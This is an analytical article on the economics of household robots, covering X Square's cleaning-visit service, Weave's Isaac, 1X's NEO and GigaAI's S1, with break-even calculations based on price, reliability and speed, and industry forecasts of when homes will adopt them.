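The service sends a robot, a cleaner and an engineer to the home. According to Newsgd's *Chinese companies roll out human-robot home cleaning services*, the robot picks up rubbish, tidies shoes and toys, and changes bin bags. The cleaner does the kitchen, bathroom and bedrooms, and deals with the customer. The engineer makes sure everything runs smoothly. Shenzhen Daily's *Shenzhen's home-cleaning robot service grabs overseas attention* (2026) adds that the robot wipes tables and helps the cleaner fold bedsheets. 梁 reports that the robot stays switched off if the customer doesn't want it.

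AFP's *AI robot cleaners leave the lab for China's living rooms* (2026) describes a visit to a flat in Beijing by a cleaner, Lin Meiqiong, and a robot, the Quanta X1 Pro. An engineer had to help the robot into the flat. While Lin scrubbed the floor on her knees, the robot collected rubbish and folded clothes from the sofa. It took several minutes to fold one pair of trousers, and the reporters thought it looked like a child folding clothes for the first time. Lin said the robot had reduced her workload "a bit".

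Customers have had mixed experiences. One man in Shenzhen scattered rubbish across his living room as a test, and the robot found and binned everything from a banana peel to small chicken bones. Yang Ning, a content creator in Beijing, told the Associated Press that watching the robot sort her shoes was "amazing", but that it was inefficient and too big for a small home (Chan, 2026, *China builds 85% of the world’s humanoids robots for cheap at scale*). A technology blogger had a worse visit, according to 金角财经. The robot got stuck near the front door for ten minutes. Later it handled shoes, then used the same gripper to try to fold a pillow cover and dropped it on the floor.

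Most of these people booked out of curiosity. Tan Pei, another Beijing customer, told AFP that she wanted to "see what it could do". Their bookings are therefore weak evidence that people would pay for the robot's work, and the price is no evidence of it, because a cleaner alone would also cost 149 yuan. Repeat bookings would be stronger evidence, but the reports don't give the number of customers who booked again.

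In a social media post on 15 April, X Square said that its robot was slower than a person and still had to get better at adapting to complicated homes. A week later its chief executive, Wang Qian, told Zhao that the visits hardly needed staff on site any more, because a remote operator could take over when the robot got stuck. The engineer was still present at the visits that reporters described in June.

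The company also aimed to deploy 1,000 robots in 2026. By June, about 200 households had booked a visit, or two or three a day since the launch, which a handful of robots could have handled. It is unclear whether X Square has met the target. A company profile from early November, *自变量机器人入局家务，家用具身智能迎来破晓时刻？* (李, 2026), covers its funding and ambitions but doesn't give the number of its robots or of the homes they have visited.

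For now the robot adds labour. A three-hour visit takes three hours of the cleaner's time and three of the engineer's. If the robot does work that would have taken the cleaner half an hour, the customer gets three and a half hours' worth of cleaning from six hours of paid work. The 149 yuan covers only the cleaner. The robots would save labour only if each engineer looked after more than six at once (3 / 0.5 = 6), which would require a remote control room and robots that seldom need help at the same time.

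X Square can accept this because it wants the data. According to 梁, Wang wants first to show people a robot that really does housework, and to prove later that the service can make money. 58.com seems to value the data too. In August it signed an agreement with a second robot maker that covers data sharing as well as deployment, according to Gasgoo's *OneRobotics, 58.com Reach Deep Cooperation* (2026). Gatsby, a San Francisco start-up, is trying to charge for the robot itself. The Rundown Robotics' *This app sends a humanoid to clean your home* reports that it sends a humanoid cleaner for 150 dollars a visit, but so far only as a pilot.

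### Robots to buy or rent

Families in the United States can also order their own robot. The main home robots on offer in late 2026 compare as follows.

| Robot | Price | Work | Human help | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac 0 (Weave) | $3,999 plus $49 a month, or $249 a month | Folds laundry that people bring to its table | Not stated | Under way, number not published |
| Isaac 1 (Weave) | $7,999 | Picks up clutter, folds simple clothes, makes the bed | Remote corrections of 5 to 10 seconds | Planned from autumn 2026 |
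| NEO (1X) | $20,000, or $499 a month | General housework | Remote operators, at least at first | Planned for 2026 |
| Qiyuan Q1 | Not fully announced | Company, games, finding things | Not stated | Planned from September 2026 |

网易's *54000 元，买一个会叠衣服的机器人，值吗？* (2026) covers the launch of Isaac 1, a 54,000-yuan robot that folds clothes, and Weave's demonstrations of it. This isn't enough to answer the question in the title, whether the robot is worth the money. According to the article, the robot has wheels and two-fingered grippers, and folds itself into its charging dock after work. When it gets stuck on a garment, it calls a Weave employee, who corrects the movement and hands control back.

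NEO is more ambitious and needs more human help. It is a soft-bodied humanoid, 5 feet 6 inches (1.68 metres) tall, that runs for four hours on a charge (Merritt, 2026, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*). It should open doors, fetch things and turn off the lights from the first day. For a chore it doesn't know, the owner can book a 1X employee to operate it, according to The Robot Report. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, expected the first deliveries to American homes at the end of 2026, with operators controlling the robot at first. In late October, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) still described NEO as controlled by an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset.

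The subscription price is too low to sustain remote steering. At an illustrative wage of 15 dollars an hour, 499 dollars a month pays for 33 hours of an operator's time, a little over an hour a day, with nothing left for the robot. Isaac 1 needs far less operator time. Even 20 ten-second corrections in one load of laundry would take a remote worker less than three and a half minutes.

It is unclear how many of these robots are in homes, and the reports don't quote any owners. Orders are also a poor guide to demand, because people can reserve a NEO with a $200 deposit. Abdullahi, in *1X's $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026*, points out that the first buyers will in effect help train the system, so 1X is charging $20,000 for roughly what GigaAI plans to offer for free.

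The Q1 avoids most of these difficulties because it does little housework. China Daily's *Robotics companies eye homes as potential market* (2026) reports that it is 88 centimetres tall, weighs 15 kilograms, and was designed mainly for company and entertainment. In *人形机器人出货量激增却难进家门*, 吴 (2026) watched one look for a vacuum flask in a showroom. The flask was in a sideboard, and the robot opened the drawer through the home's central control system, without touching it. A motor in a drawer is much cheaper than an arm that can open any drawer, but the family would have to buy motorised furniture as well as the robot.

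### What could the S1 cost?

GigaAI hasn't announced a price. Shang, the S1's project manager, says each robot is still too expensive for ordinary families. The team hopes to lower the cost through mass production and Chinese-made core components, and Hubei province wants 85% of such components to come from local suppliers.

吴 puts the hardware cost of a high-performance humanoid at 300,000 to 600,000 yuan. The S1 may cost less because it has wheels instead of legs, but its arms could still be expensive. At the Wuzhen fair in November, staff told 人民日报海外版 that a single arm for a massage robot costs 30,000 yuan to make. At that price, two arms would cost GigaAI 60,000 yuan, not including the base, cameras or computer.

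The company's own survey found that the public considers 50,000 to 100,000 yuan acceptable, China Daily reports. The article doesn't say how many people took part, who they were or what they thought the robot could do. Anyone who had just seen the promotional video, in which the robot stir-fries eggs and cleans a toilet, may have had a much better robot than the S1 in mind. People also tend to say they would pay more than they actually do, so the range is probably an upper limit.

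Isaac 1's price is near the bottom of that range, and NEO's, at about 135,000 yuan, is above the top. The average humanoid cost 46,000 dollars (about 310,000 yuan) in 2025, according to Morgan Stanley figures in Chan's report. The bank expects the average to fall to about 21,000 dollars (142,000 yuan) by 2050, which is still more than the survey's respondents would accept. But that average includes powerful industrial machines, and some Chinese humanoids already sell for less than 6,000 dollars, so a cheap home robot could arrive much sooner, although making one that does enough work is the harder problem.

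### The break-even sum

A robot pays for itself if it replaces enough hours of work that the family would otherwise have to buy. If the price is *P*, the service life *L* years and the yearly upkeep *U*, the robot costs *P*/*L* + *U* a year. Dividing by a cleaner's hourly rate, *w*, gives the hours it must replace:

*H* = (*P*/*L* + *U*) / *w*

X Square's customers in Shenzhen and Beijing pay about 50 yuan an hour. A cleaner in Wuhan, where wages are lower, probably charges less, so using their rate for Wuhan favours the robot. Suppose also that the robot lasts five years and repairs, insurance and electricity cost a tenth of its price each year.

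| Price | Cost per year | Hours to replace per year | Per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 yuan (bottom of the survey's range) | 15,000 yuan | 300 | 5.8 |
| 100,000 yuan (top of the range) | 30,000 yuan | 600 | 11.5 |
| 135,000 yuan (NEO) | 40,500 yuan | 810 | 15.6 |
| 300,000 yuan (low estimate for humanoid hardware) | 90,000 yuan | 1,800 | 35 |

If Wuhan's cleaners charge 40 yuan an hour, the hours needed to break even all rise by a quarter. If the robot lasts only three years, they rise by 44%. Three years may be realistic, given that GigaAI planned to replace the S1 within months. Renting moves the risk of early replacement to the company. NEO's purchase price equals 40 months of its subscription, so renting makes more sense for anyone who expects a much better robot within three years.

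Wang told Zhao that people spend a fifth to a quarter as much time on housework as on their jobs. That is 8 to 10 hours a week for someone who works 40 hours, and 16 to 20 for a couple who both do. To pay for itself, a robot at the top of the survey's range would have to take over more than half of the couple's housework. A humanoid at 300,000 yuan could not pay for itself even if it did all of it.

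### How much is reliability worth?

The sum so far assumes that the robot's work costs the owner no time. In practice someone has to give instructions, check the result and deal with the failures. Suppose that the robot attempts chores that would take a person *h* hours a year and finishes a share *p* of them. The owner spends a fraction *s* of the chores' normal time on supervising. A failed chore has to be done by hand, which cancels the saving, and clearing up after the robot takes a further fraction *c* of the chore's time. The hours the owner really saves are

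*h* × (*p* − *s* − *c*(1 − *p*))

If, for illustration, *s* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.5, an hour of chores requires six minutes of supervision from the owner, plus half an hour of clearing up if the robot fails. The last two columns show how many hours of human work per week the robot would have to attempt in order to pay for itself.

| Success rate | Share of the time saved | At 50,000 yuan | At 100,000 yuan |
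|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 24% | 24 hours | 48 hours |
| 75% | 53% | 11 hours | 22 hours |
| 90% | 75% | 7.7 hours | 15 hours |
| 99% | 89% | 6.5 hours | 13 hours |

At a 56% success rate, the rate from Figure's rented homes, even the cheaper robot would have to do more housework than a couple has to be worth its price. At 90%, it would have to do less than half of their housework. Below 40%, the robot takes more of its owner's time than it saves. 吴 cites media reports that Stanford's AI Index puts humanoids' success rate in real homes at about 12%, well below that threshold.

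The same sum can be run backwards to estimate what the S1's chores are worth. Suppose it spares a family half an hour a day of making breakfast, clearing tables and loading the dishwasher, and two hours a week of folding laundry and putting it away. That makes 5.5 hours a week, or 286 hours a year, which a cleaner would do for 14,300 yuan. With the same service life and upkeep, the family would break even at these prices:

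- about 11,000 yuan if the S1 succeeds 56% of the time;
- about 36,000 yuan at 90%;
- about 42,000 yuan at 99%.

Raising the success rate from 56% to 90% more than triples what the robot is worth, while raising it further to 99% adds only about 18%. If the family trusted a 99% robot enough to cut supervision to a fiftieth of the chores' time, its value would rise to 46,000 yuan, still below the lowest price in GigaAI's survey. The S1 couldn't justify 50,000 yuan by doing only breakfast and laundry, however well it did them. It would need to do more chores as well as make fewer mistakes.

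These sums leave out accidents. They also value every hour at a cleaner's rate, which suits some families better than others. A couple who have never hired a cleaner may not think an hour of folding is worth 50 yuan. But nobody can hire a cleaner for ten minutes at breakfast, so help that is always in the house may be worth more per hour than a weekly visit. For the couple aged 75 who wrote to GigaAI, the time saved hardly matters. If the robot let them go on living at home, the relevant comparison would be with the cost of a carer or a care home, but the robot would have to be far more dependable.

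Speed isn't in the formula, because a privately owned robot can take all day, but it matters once several homes share one. Suppose a service company buys a robot for 300,000 yuan and keeps it busy eight hours a day, 300 days a year. At 90,000 yuan a year, each hour costs 37.5 yuan, which is less than a cleaner. But if the robot works at 40% of a person's pace, roughly Memo's rate for folding, the work a person does in an hour costs 94 yuan. The robot would have to reach 75% of a person's pace to match the cleaner's price, even with free transport and no engineer.

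Sharing could therefore let families afford to use an expensive robot before they can buy one, provided the robot becomes much faster and can work alone. X Square's service is set up in the right way for sharing, but the company admits that its robots are currently too slow.

### When will ordinary homes have one?

People in the Chinese industry give surprisingly similar dates.

| Speaker | Forecast (2026) | Implied date | Interest |
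|---|---|---|---|
| Shang Dengke, S1 project manager | Ordinary families in 3 to 5 years | 2029 to 2031 | Is developing the S1 |
| Huang Quanzhou, Hubei innovation centre | Expensive estates and care homes in 1 to 3 years, ordinary homes in 5 or more | 2031 or later | The centre helped develop the S1 |
| Qian Dongqi, chairman of Ecovacs | 3 years for an optimist, 5 for a pessimist | 2029 to 2031 | Sells robot vacuums |
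| SPDB International, a broker | Large-scale adoption after 2030 | 2031 or later | Advises investors |

武 calls Shang's forecast optimistic and presents it as an answer to when robots will enter ordinary homes "like cars". Huang compared robots to refrigerators and washing machines, which nearly every home has. Shang and Huang are therefore forecasting different levels of ownership, and could both be right. Huang's route through richer estates and care homes fits the break-even calculation, because richer households mind the price less and care homes can keep a robot busy all day.

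All four are tied to the business. GigaAI and its partners need investors and volunteers now, and a date three to five years away is close enough to attract them but too far off for anyone to check soon. Qian is a little more convincing because his company knows what it takes to sell robots to families, though he too would gain from a larger market. People with less to sell are more cautious. Samm Sacks of New America, an American think tank, told the Associated Press there was "a long way to go" before people would feel comfortable with humanoids caring for children or the elderly at home. The roboticist Benjie Holson estimates at least six years.

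Prices would have to fall fast to meet the earlier dates. A robot that costs 300,000 yuan today would need to get about 20% cheaper every year to reach 100,000 yuan in five years, or 31% cheaper to reach it in three. Morgan Stanley's forecast for the average humanoid implies a price drop of about 3% a year.

Robot makers expect mass production to lower prices, but they can't mass-produce a robot that nobody can afford, as Chibo Tang, an investor at Gobi Partners, told the Associated Press. Sales to other customers may solve this problem. China shipped more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, 吴 reports, compared with about 18,000 worldwide in all of 2025. In 2025, more than 60% went to entertainment, education and research, and very few went to homes. Household robots can use many of the same motors and sensors, so their parts could become cheaper before families buy any. Software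 for housework won't benefit nearly as much from entertainment robots.

### The lesson of the robot vacuum

iRobot has sold more than 50 million Roomba vacuums, according to Asplund in *$5T/year human-shaped Roomba*. These sales support Cao Qixin's case for machines with one narrow job. They also show that people will let a robot roam their homes and will put up with an imperfect one.

Its economics are very different from the S1's, though. On the assumptions above, a vacuum that costs 3,000 yuan (an illustrative price) has to save only 18 hours a year, or about 20 minutes a week. Its failures also do little harm, so *c* in the formula is close to zero. A missed corner is no dirtier than before, and if the vacuum gets stuck under the sofa, someone pulls it out. If *s* is only 0.02, a machine that succeeds 56% of the time still saves its owner 54% of the work, compared with 24% for the robot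 in the table.

So a home robot doesn't have to be nearly perfect at everything to be worth having. It could start with chores where mistakes do little harm, such as picking up toys, and handle wine glasses later. This would suit Isaac 1, which Weave presents as an appliance more than as a humanoid, and GigaAI could take the same approach by offering the S1 for laundry first. But an arm that only picks up toys has to be very cheap, and the vacuum's success is no evidence that families would pay 20 or 30 times as much for a machine that does a few more chores.

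iRobot invented a popular robot and had revenue of 1.6 billion dollars in 2021, but it filed for bankruptcy protection in December 2025 after a sale to Amazon fell through. Buyers of a home robot would depend on its maker for updates, repairs and perhaps remote operators. A robot that loses this support after two years costs far more per hour of use than one that lasts five.
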